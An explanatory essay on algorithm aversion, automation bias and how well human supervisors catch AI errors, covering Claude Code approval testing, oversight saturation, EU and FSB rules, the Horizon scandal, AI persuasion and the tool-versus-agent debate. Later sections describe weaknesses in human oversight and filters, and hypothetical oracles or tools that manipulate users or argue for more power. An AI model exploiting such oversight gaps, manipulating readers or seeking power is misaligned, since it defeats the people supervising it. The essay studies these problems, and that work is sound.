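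When 70 American national security professionals made similar forecasts, they gave little weight to advice from any source. Those who received an algorithm's advice were less accurate than members of the public who had received the same advice.

### Why the two findings are compatible

Logg's participants never saw how accurate the algorithm was. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model's results also tended to choose it, or were evenly divided. In both sets of experiments, then, most people were willing to start with a machine. The findings differ because only the 2015 experiments showed some participants the machine's errors.

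People's preference also depends on who the human alternative is, because some apparent distrust of machines is confidence in their own judgement. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and let participants base their pay on either an algorithm's estimate or a human's. When the human estimate came from another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the estimate was their own.

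Outside the laboratory, people rarely see a fair sample of a machine's errors. Everyone can see the mistake when a man released under a parole formula commits a robbery, but nobody finds out when the formula keeps a harmless man in prison. A bank's customers notice the legitimate payments that a fraud program blocks, but not the thefts it prevents. People can therefore lose or keep confidence in a machine for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy.

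### Dating, medicine and moral decisions

People's trust in algorithms also depends on the task. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) asked people about a wide range of tasks and found that they trusted algorithms less with tasks that seemed subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, than with ones that seemed measurable, such as analysing data. People became more willing to use an algorithm for a task when the researchers described the task as measurable.

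This seems to contradict the experiment in which people preferred an algorithm's advice about attraction. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports one explanation, that Logg's participants were judging on other people's behalf, whereas studies that found aversion asked people about choices for themselves.

Research on medicine supports this explanation. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, offered students a free test for stress. Of those told that a doctor would interpret the result, 40% signed up, compared with 27% of those told that a computer with the same stated accuracy would do it. The researchers traced the difference to *uniqueness neglect*, their term for the worry that a machine will overlook what is special about a patient. The resistance disappeared when the patient was somebody else, when the researchers described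 the machine as tailoring its care to each patient, or when a doctor made the final decision with the machine's support.

People resist machine judgement more stubbornly when the decision is moral. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies on decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People objected to machines making these decisions even when the outcome was good, partly because they thought machines can neither fully think nor feel. Limiting the machine to advice or describing it as more expert made it more acceptable, but neither reliably removed the objection.

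These participants judged imaginary cases, and someone may disapprove of a machine in a story but use one when it is cheaper or quicker. Still, the result is consistent with the principled objection to the sentencing machine, which would also apply even if the outcomes were good. It shows that many people without any training in philosophy share the objection, but it does not show that the objection is correct.

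### What the combined studies show

People's preferences depend on so many conditions that a single experiment reveals little about people in general. Two meta-analyses from 2025 pool hundreds of results. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and do not think the task needs to be personalised. According to MIT Sloan, the review covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, and people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting.

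A panel of coders rated the tasks for how capable AI seems at them and how much personal treatment they need. The table below shows the results with the tasks split at the median of each rating. The effect size *d* is the average difference between people's reactions to AI and to humans, divided by the spread of those reactions. A positive value means that people reacted more favourably to AI. The last column converts *d* into the chance that one person rating an AI gives a higher rating than another person rating a human at the same task, assuming that ratings follow a bell curve.

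| How capable AI seems | Need for personal treatment | *d* | AI rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.20 | 56 times in 100 |
| High | High | −0.36 | 40 times in 100 |
| Low | High | −0.40 | 39 times in 100 |
| Low | Low | −0.70 | 31 times in 100 |

As expected, people prefer AI for tasks at which it seems more capable, but the second row shows that capability alone is not enough. Results also vary widely around the averages. Even for tasks in the first row, the researchers expected most new studies to find results between −0.26 and 0.66, so people will still resist AI for some tasks of this kind.

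*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* also tested whether ratings of how much logic or emotion a task involves predict when people prefer AI. These ratings are close to the distinction Castelo and colleagues drew, but neither was a significant predictor. The worry about being treated as an average case therefore looks like a better explanation than subjectivity, although the two often occur together.

The second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a mild average aversion to AI of −0.21, which means the AI would get the higher rating 44 times in 100. People reacted worst to robots, and worse in transport and public safety than in business. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies, which suggests that imaginary scenarios make people look more hostile to machines than they are.

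Questionnaires that ask people to choose directly between a human and an algorithm also show no general rejection of machine judgement. In *Worse Than Human?* (2022), American consumers preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker in a range of everyday scenarios, especially when it offered a practical advantage. *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided. Many participants moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not change their minds.

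### Countries, and change over time

People in experiments have become less averse to AI. *Not all AI is created equal* covers two decades of experiments, and average aversion is close to zero in the most recent years. The change is clearest in people's opinions of AI's competence, which makes sense because AI has become more competent.

*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About two thirds said they used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. In the countries that the same team had surveyed in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, people now trusted AI less and worried about it more, even though they used it more.

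Both trends can be real, because someone can think a machine is good at its job and still worry about what companies and governments will do with it. Her use of it is also weak evidence of trust, since she may check everything it produces, or her employer may require her to use it.

The same survey found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Wealth cannot be the whole explanation, because attitudes also differ between wealthy countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with only 16% of South Koreans.

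Differences between countries may have causes other than culture. People who expect AI to bring them a better doctor have more reason to welcome it than people who expect it to take their job, and online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach educated, urban people. To isolate the effect of culture, a researcher would have to compare people with similar jobs, incomes and experience of AI, and ask them about the same decision.

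Very little of this evidence concerns AI agents. None of the articles in the first meta-analysis was published after 2022, and most of the experiments described here involve a forecast, a recommendation or a single decision. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis covering more than 119,000 people, separates accepting AI as a tool from accepting it as an agent. That seems wise, because a manager can like a machine's sales forecast without agreeing to let it order the stock. The medical and moral experiments both suggest that people accept advice from a machine more readily than a decision by it, but they don't show how people feel after a year of working with an agent.

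### Whether the resistance is a mistake

In the forecasting experiments, much of the resistance to the model looks like a bias. Participants wanted money and would have earned more by using the model, which many of them had seen outperform human forecasters. They were also reassured when they could change its forecasts by just 2 percentiles, which should not have helped if they feared large errors.

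The same bias in a supervisor can be expensive. In the earlier example of the payments desk, a clerk's reviews and wrong overrulings cost about £30 per payment. If each of the program's errors costs £200,000 and she catches half of them, she saves the bank £100 per payment, well above what she costs. But if a few visible errors make her so suspicious that she overrules 10% of correct outputs instead of 1%, her cost rises to about £120 per payment, and the bank would do better without her.

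It can be reasonable to judge a machine more harshly than a person for the same mistake. Suppose a bank believes its new payment program has a 95% chance of being sound, with an error rate of 1%, and a 5% chance of having a hidden defect, with an error rate of 20%. A defective program is 20 times as likely to make an error on a given payment, so one early error raises the probability of a defect from 5% to about 51%. The bank should now expect the program to get about 11% of payments wrong. An experienced clerk with a known error rate of 2% is the better choice. A single mistake by her would not change the bank's estimate, because it already knows how often she errs.

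This defence fits unfamiliar software that may have inherited defects, but it fits the forecasting experiments badly, because no forecaster predicts exact percentiles and a miss there revealed no hidden flaw. It also assumes that people can foresee human mistakes better than a machine's. They often can, but some of their confidence is misplaced. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found in 2021 that patients believed they understood how a doctor reaches a diagnosis better than how an algorithm does, although they could explain neither very well.

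An experiment could distinguish bias from reasonable caution by offering people two machines with the same average error. One would make many small errors, and the other would be almost perfect but occasionally fail badly without warning. Cautious people would resist the second machine more, and would come to accept the first as they saw more of its results. People who merely dislike errors by machines would also resist the first, perhaps more than the second, because they would see it err more often.

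Rejecting machine judgement can also protect people from the machine's owner. Suppose an insurer's staff wrongly decide six claims in every 100, rejecting three valid ones and paying three invalid ones. The insurer replaces them with a program that makes only four errors, all of them rejections of valid claims. The program is more accurate overall, but honest customers are worse off because it rejects one more valid claim in every 100. A customer can reasonably ask for a human even if she has never seen these figures and only suspects that the company set up the program in its own favour.

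Most of the experiments could not have detected a fear of being cheated by the machine, because the researchers built an honest model and had nothing to gain from its errors. The one piece of evidence against this motive comes from Yalcin and colleagues (2022), who found that people were less pleased to be accepted by an algorithm than by a person, but felt much the same about being rejected by either. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) cites the study for showing that reactions depend on whether a decision is favourable, but people who feared being cheated by the machine should also have minded its rejections more than a person's.

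A direct test would keep the machine and its accuracy the same and change only who controls it. Researchers would tell some customers that the insurer can alter the program whenever it likes, and others that an independent body chose the program and publishes its errors. If resistance were much lower in the second group, customers would be objecting to the insurer rather than the machine. A human supervisor would then help only if she did not answer to the insurer, since an employee with a target for rejected claims can do the same harm as the program.

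## How well human supervisors catch machine errors

All three reasons for supervision assume that a person checking a machine's actions before they take effect will prevent harm. How much harm she prevents depends largely on *c*, the share of errors she catches. The earlier examples used invented rates of 50% and 90%, but many of the rates researchers have measured are much lower.

### Bainbridge's ironies

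Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, explained in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In a highly automated plant, the operator's remaining job is to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Monitoring a machine and taking over when it fails both get harder as the machine gets better. An operator who rarely controls the process by hand loses practice, but when a failure returns control to her, the process is probably already behaving strangely and requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep a close watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody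 has to notice when the alarm fails.

Bainbridge also argued that if a company installs a computer to weigh more factors than a person can, and to do it faster, no operator can verify the computer's decisions by repeating them in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which need intervention least often, may need the most investment in operator training.

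Later experiments fit her account. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for targets in images resembling those from a baggage scanner. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. The rarity of the targets alone caused the increase, so a supervisor will tend to miss a larger share of a machine's errors when the machine makes few of them.

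Doctors may become less skilled at finding growths in the bowel after they start using AI to help them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such AI, comparing examinations that doctors carried out without it before and after its introduction. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

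### When the aid is silent or wrong

*Automation bias* means accepting a machine's output with less scrutiny than the available evidence calls for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999). Students flew a simple flight simulator while watching gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that told them when a gauge needed attention. They knew the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

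A few times, the aid failed to mention a gauge that needed a response. Students with the aid responded to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students without it. At other times, the aid recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, and students followed the bad advice about 65% of the time.

An aid can still reduce the total number of missed events. Suppose a student always responds when the aid prompts her and misses 41% of the events it fails to flag. A student without an aid misses 3% of all events. The student with the aid misses fewer overall as long as the aid fails to flag less than about 7% of them. She does worse only when the aid fails, but a supervisor is there to catch those failures.

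Experience only partly protects supervisors from being misled by a machine's errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

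Skitka and colleagues found in a later experiment that people made fewer such errors if they expected to have to justify their accuracy. Adding a second crew member did not help. A bank that requires two clerks to approve a payment should therefore not assume that each will make up for the other's inattention.

### Combining people and AI

A supervisor can also do harm by overruling a machine that was right. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined the net effect across 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The shortfall was modest, about 0.23 standard deviations.

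People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but they usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

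The supervision formula shows that people probably did worse than the AI on the hotel reviews because they overruled too many of its correct answers. The AI made 27 errors in every 100 reviews. Someone who corrected 30% of them would gain about eight correct answers. To end up four answers worse off, they would also have to overrule about 17% of the AI's 73 correct answers. People who are worse than a machine at a task are often also worse at telling which of its answers to reject.

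Results were better for creating things, such as text or images, than for making decisions. But only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the gain there was small enough to be due to chance. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so nearly all of them used systems much weaker than today's.

Studies of newer systems do not suggest that people have become better at catching errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnostic advice from GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024. All of the doctors had taken a course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. That group scored about 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound advice. The sample was small, but it shows that training in AI does not by itself prevent people from being misled by wrong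 advice.

### Approval fatigue

The largest direct measurement of a catch rate for AI agents comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Its programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an ordinary permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for.

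Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. A trained model used as an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers would have added little to the automatic check. They refused only six of the 116 commands that it let through, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers and the check largely caught the same commands, much as separately written versions of a program often fail on the same inputs.

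The testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so programmers guarding their own files might do better. Even so, the setting alone does not easily explain a fall from 17% to 5% within a session. The experiment also covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the automatic check blocks harmless ones.

Anthropic also reports that real users approve 97% of requests. This does not by itself show that they are inattentive, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which may mean that they think harder about a few large decisions than about hundreds of small ones. But people can also reject a plan because they want something else, so this figure does not measure how often they catch errors either.

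Many users have stopped reviewing commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the permission request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the file. Because the study looked only at failures, it does not measure how often approval works.

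In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for individual and team subscribers. Most of the agent's steps now run without anyone's consent, so the agent is monitored if the user is watching and autonomous otherwise. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Some users seem to supervise agents by interrupting them rather than approving each action. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent work longer without approving each step but interrupted it more often. They may have learned when to intervene, but they also have more chances to interrupt during longer runs, and an interruption does not prove that anything was wrong.

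In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to these agents. A user has to pursue her own goal while judging the agent's plan, its tools and the possible consequences of each step. Programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do. If developers train later models on users' responses, careless approvals could also teach an agent that bad actions are acceptable. The paper recommends pauses at important points, rotating supervisors, and regular practice without the agent. It offers no experiment showing how many more errors supervisors would catch with these measures.

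### Petrov and the Patriot crews

Two military cases suggest when a supervisor can do better. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre when satellites reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. He correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence system classified a returning British Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The crew approved the shot, which killed both airmen. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), that unit's system was in automatic mode when an officer ordered the launchers made ready, and it fired without anyone deciding to attack.

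The crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide, whereas Petrov had several minutes because a missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive.

Petrov also had reasons for doubt that did not come from the satellites. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and Soviet ground radar had not detected any. Almost everything the Patriot crew knew came from the system that had made the mistake. Their battery had no working link to the wider military network, through which they could have learned about friendly aircraft nearby, and the Tornado's identification signal probably wasn't working.

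Petrov and the Patriot crew both had the authority to refuse, but they had learned to use it differently. Petrov was an engineer by training and knew that the satellite system was new and imperfect. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust their system. The crew also believed a missile was heading for them, so they could have died if they hesitated.

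Neither case shows how often supervisors catch machine errors. Petrov later said that he had not been certain, and if the missiles had been real, the same decision would have been a disastrous error. His report was also only one step in a chain, and senior officers might have doubted the warning without him. The Defense Science Board, an American advisory panel, pointed out that about 60 Patriot units were operating among some 41,000 allied flights. With that many chances to misidentify an aircraft, even a system that is very rarely wrong will sometimes make a fatal mistake.

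### When supervision stops paying

In the payments example, a clerk's reviews and mistaken overrulings cost about £30 per payment, and the program makes one error in every 1,000 payments. Supervision pays if *c* × *L* is more than £30,000, where *c* is the share of errors the clerk catches and *L* is the loss from an error. The table applies some of the measured catch rates to this example. The rates come from very different tasks, so they only indicate how much the answer can vary.

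| Situation in which researchers measured the rate | Catch rate | Supervision pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Students watching gauges with no aid | 97% | £31,000 |
| Students whose aid stayed silent | 59% | £51,000 |
| Most experienced radiologists, wrong suggestion | 46% | £65,000 |
| Students whose aid gave wrong advice | 35% | £86,000 |
| Testers approving an agent's commands | 13.6% | £221,000 |
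| The same, after 50 or more requests | 5% | £600,000 |

At the original loss of £1,000,000 per error, even a clerk with a catch rate of 5% is worth employing, because she saves £50 per payment. But if the program comes to make a tenth as many errors, every threshold in the table rises tenfold, and Bainbridge's argument implies that the clerk's catch rate will fall. So a clerk who was clearly worth her wages when the bank installed the program may not be after a few upgrades.

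A careless review is cheap. If a clerk who costs £40 an hour glances at each payment for five seconds, each review costs about 6p. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong and she never rejects a correct one, catching 5% of errors pays for itself whenever an error costs more than about £1,100.

A bank can have good reason to keep a poor supervisor and still be wrong to rely on her. If she catches 5% of a program's errors, the other 95% go through, so a program that was too dangerous to run unsupervised is almost as dangerous under her supervision.

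### One reviewer and 6,000 actions an hour

Suppose a bank's agents take 6,000 actions an hour and get one in 1,000 wrong, making six errors an hour. A single reviewer approving every action would have 0.6 seconds for each. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had worked at a similar pace, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 claims that they rejected with the help of a computer system. Cigna disputed the report's description of its process.

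If a proper review takes 30 seconds, she can check 120 actions an hour, or 2% of the total. Suppose she picks them at random and catches 60% of the errors among them. She then catches 0.02 × 0.6, or 1.2%, of all errors. She will come across an error about once every eight hours and catch one about every 14 hours. She could easily work a whole shift without seeing an error, and people's attention fails in this kind of work. The bank would need 50 reviewers to check every action this carefully.

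*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition *oversight saturation* and warns that it can last a long time before anything visibly fails.

A better approach is to choose which actions she sees. If a filter sends her the 120 most suspicious actions each hour, and these include 80% of the errors, her overall catch rate rises to 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. One in 25 of the actions she sees is then wrong, which should also help her stay alert. But nobody reviews the other 5,880 actions, so the bank depends on the filter as much as on her. An attacker who knows how the filter works will try to make his payments look ordinary.

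### Rules that require a supervisor

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act counts a program that scores loan applicants as high-risk, but makes an exception for fraud detection. The supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard, reverse or stop it. The article also says supervisors should remain aware of automation bias. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

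An amending law postponed the rules for most high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Article 14 requires "effective" oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch. Staff with a clear screen, a stop button and a lesson on automation bias might still miss most errors. Awareness is a weak remedy, since the students in the flight simulator still made errors after being told that their aid was fallible.

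The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, addressed AI agents in its June 2026 draft of non-binding guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The draft proposed requiring approval by one or two people before an agent makes a payment above a certain value. It also told firms to check whether their supervisors were effective, for example by investigating those who approve everything.

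The board published its final version on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report, states that how closely people supervise a system should depend on how important and risky its use is and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is.

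Like the filter in the example, triggers of this kind save the reviewer's attention for the actions that matter most. They need careful design. If the threshold is £10,000, a thief can avoid review by sending 100 payments of £9,900, so the bank also needs a limit on the total.

The final guidance also drops advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It warns instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may pursue their goals in unexpected ways. A manager used to supervising people may look for human mistakes in an agent and miss those that no employee would make. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes a warning that an agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools or prompts, so the catch rate a bank measured before such a change may be out of date.

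### Green's charge and the case for testing supervisors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some banned fully automated decisions, while others required a person to have discretion or meaningful input. Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that requiring it anyway makes faulty systems seem acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the person overseeing the system.

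The second step is more serious, because it implies that a supervisor can leave people worse off than no supervisor would. Suppose a government would refuse to run a program alone if its error rate were above *p*, but accepts a higher rate, *q*, because someone is supervising it. The errors that reach the public rise from *p* to *q*(1−*c*), so supervision has done harm if

*q*/*p* > 1/(1−*c*)

If supervisors caught 90% of errors, the government could accept ten times as many from the program before the public was worse off, and if they caught 50%, it could accept twice as many. At the 13.6% that Anthropic measured, an increase of only about 16% would cancel the benefit of supervision. Green does not show how far agencies lower their standards for a program when a person is involved, and nobody seems to have measured it.

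Defenders of oversight can reply that these results come from badly designed supervision. A reviewer who makes her own judgement before seeing the machine's is less likely to defer to it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that requiring steps like this reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, although people liked these designs less than simpler ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes alternatives to approving or rejecting each step, such as reviewing a whole plan in advance, changing a proposed action, or having the agent flag irreversible steps.

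An employer can also test its supervisors by planting errors. A bank cannot calculate a clerk's catch rate from normal work, because it doesn't know how many errors she missed, but it can count how many planted errors she catches. Airports do this by inserting images of fictional weapons into the pictures that baggage screeners see, and Anthropic used the same method when it swapped the text of a request.

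Suppose a clerk reviews 100 payments a day and one payment in 1,000 is wrong. She will see a real error about once every ten days. If the bank adds one false payment a day, which its systems will never send, it will have 100 results after about five months, enough to estimate a catch rate of around 60% to within ten percentage points. The false payments also make errors eleven times as common on her screen, which should make her more attentive.

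Green would probably welcome this, because he does not want to abolish supervision. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to present evidence that the algorithm is suitable for the task and that the planned supervision works, and the public should be able to review that evidence. Article 14 lets a company proceed once it has designed its system for effective oversight, while Green would make it measure first whether the oversight works.

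Planted errors can only resemble mistakes somebody has thought of. A clerk who reliably spots false invoices may still approve a payment that an inherited defect has altered in an unexpected way. An intruder who controls her screen can also hide his payments from her, however well she does on the tests.

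## Whether a machine can be kept to giving advice

If clerks approve almost anything a program proposes, a bank could limit the program to giving advice. This would make the bank safer only if bad advice did less harm than bad actions. The bank would also have to keep this limit after its competitors had dropped theirs.

The British Post Office's accounting system shows how much harm a machine can do without any power to act.

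### Horizon's false shortfalls

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Fujitsu's Horizon system in its branches. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster, who usually ran the branch as a small business, to make up the difference.

Some of the shortfalls were not real. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, a clerk recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash, but the screen did not close. Each time she pressed Enter again, Horizon recorded another £8,000, until the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

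Horizon worked as an advisory system in these cases. It reported a shortfall, and people decided whether to demand the money or prosecute. More than 900 subpostmasters were convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Some other counts are nearer 700, probably because they include only the Post Office's own prosecutions. Seema Misra was pregnant when she went to prison in 2010 for a £74,000 theft she had not committed. Lee Castleton went bankrupt after challenging the Post Office in a civil case.

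Mayer Brown counts only 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, so the yearly rate rose about sevenfold. The increase should have made people suspicious of Horizon, but anyone who trusted the system could conclude that it was revealing thefts that had gone unnoticed in paper accounts.

An auditor, an investigator, a prosecutor and a court could each have stopped a wrongful case, but they all relied on Horizon's figures, so a mistake that misled one was likely to mislead the others. If each had independently noticed half of the false shortfalls, only one in 16 would have got past all four.

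### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer's records to show that it had been operating properly. Mason recounts in *Evidence from computers* that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, decided in 1997 that this section served "no useful purpose" and thought that repealing it would not put too heavy a burden on defendants.

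The lawyer Paul Marshall argues that the Commission wrongly assumed that most computer errors were visible to operators and were caused by their incorrect input. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* adds that the Post Office had lobbied for the change. The Post Office later knew of defects that subpostmasters could not see, and did not tell the people it was prosecuting.

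Defendants therefore needed evidence that only their accusers had. After hundreds of subpostmasters sued together, a High Court judge found in December 2019 that software errors could have caused the apparent shortfalls, as Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?* explains. Parliament overturned about 900 convictions in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* reports that in 2026 the Post Office was still contesting appeals by people convicted on evidence from systems that Horizon replaced.

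The UK government blames the wrongful convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and points out that changing the presumption would not stop people from misleading a court. But the presumption made it easier to hide the defects, because the Post Office did not have to show that Horizon worked.

The presumption probably still applies. The UK government asked for views on changing it in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), and in September 2026 the page still listed this as a closed call for evidence with no outcome. A return to section 69 could force prosecutors to prove that every phone and camera was reliable. According to EWI, a body for expert witnesses, the Justice Ministry wants any change to cover evidence that software generates, but not evidence that a device merely records. The shortfalls that Horizon calculated would presumably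 count as software-generated evidence.

The police are starting to use AI to sort evidence. Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process* says that some fraud cases involve more than four million documents, and that the government plans to introduce AI summaries nationwide by 2027. Prosecutors must give the defence any material that might help it. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* warns that such material may be an innocuous-looking email whose importance is clear only from the rest of the case. If the AI ranks the email as irrelevant, the officer who decides what to disclose may never read it.

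### Advice that argues back

Horizon could only report figures, but a language model can also argue for its advice and answer objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with skilled human persuaders.

Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AI moved their ratings by about 13 points, compared with a control group who chatted about an unrelated topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by about eight points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000.

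In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had been coached on its methods. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of its claims were false.

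These models were following instructions to persuade, so the results do not show that an ordinary AI adviser would push its users towards a decision. A bank clerk also has records to check the advice against. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from about 13 points to two, but that would not protect a clerk who approves a payment a minute after reading the advice. A bank could limit its program to short warnings in a fixed format, which would leave less room for persuasion.

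Confining a machine to advice doesn't stop its defects from causing harm, because people may believe its mistakes. The machine, and anyone who has taken it over, can also still influence whoever decides. But the restriction slows an intruder down, because he needs a person to carry out each harmful step.

### Tools, oracles and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that AI developers build tools instead of agents. Both would calculate which action best served a goal. An agent would then carry out the action, while a tool would show it to the user, along with alternatives and their likely consequences. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans a route but does not drive the car. Some researchers feared that a powerful AI with a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. Karnofsky answered that a user could reject a tool's bad plan.

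In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a system that only answers questions an "oracle" and thought it would be easier to contain than an agent. But an oracle with its own goals might choose answers for their effect on the reader, and even one that answered truthfully would give great power to whoever controlled it. Comparing the answers of several differently built oracles might expose manipulation. Bostrom also warned that software searching widely for a plan could find one that met the stated goal in a harmful way its user had not foreseen.

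A comment in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, an online discussion of Karnofsky's proposal, gives the example of a medical program that eliminates a disease by writing a report so frightening that the patient kills himself. The commenter thought a tool would tend to avoid this by working out its answer separately from how to present it.

Even a tool that presents its plans honestly might recommend giving it more power. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan uses the user's resources most effectively, and that the AI is one of those resources. A program asked how to prevent fraud at a bank might correctly answer that the bank should let it block payments. The bank can refuse, but each time it gives up a benefit that the program has described.

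### Gwern's argument that agents will win

In 2016 Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that advice-only systems would lose out to agents. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A machine that acts by itself is faster and cheaper than one whose user must carry out every step.
2. Learning to choose actions also makes a machine more intelligent, because it can choose which data to study, which calculations to run and which tools to use.
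3. People who use faster, more intelligent machines will outcompete people who do not.
4. Machines that act will therefore replace machines that only advise.

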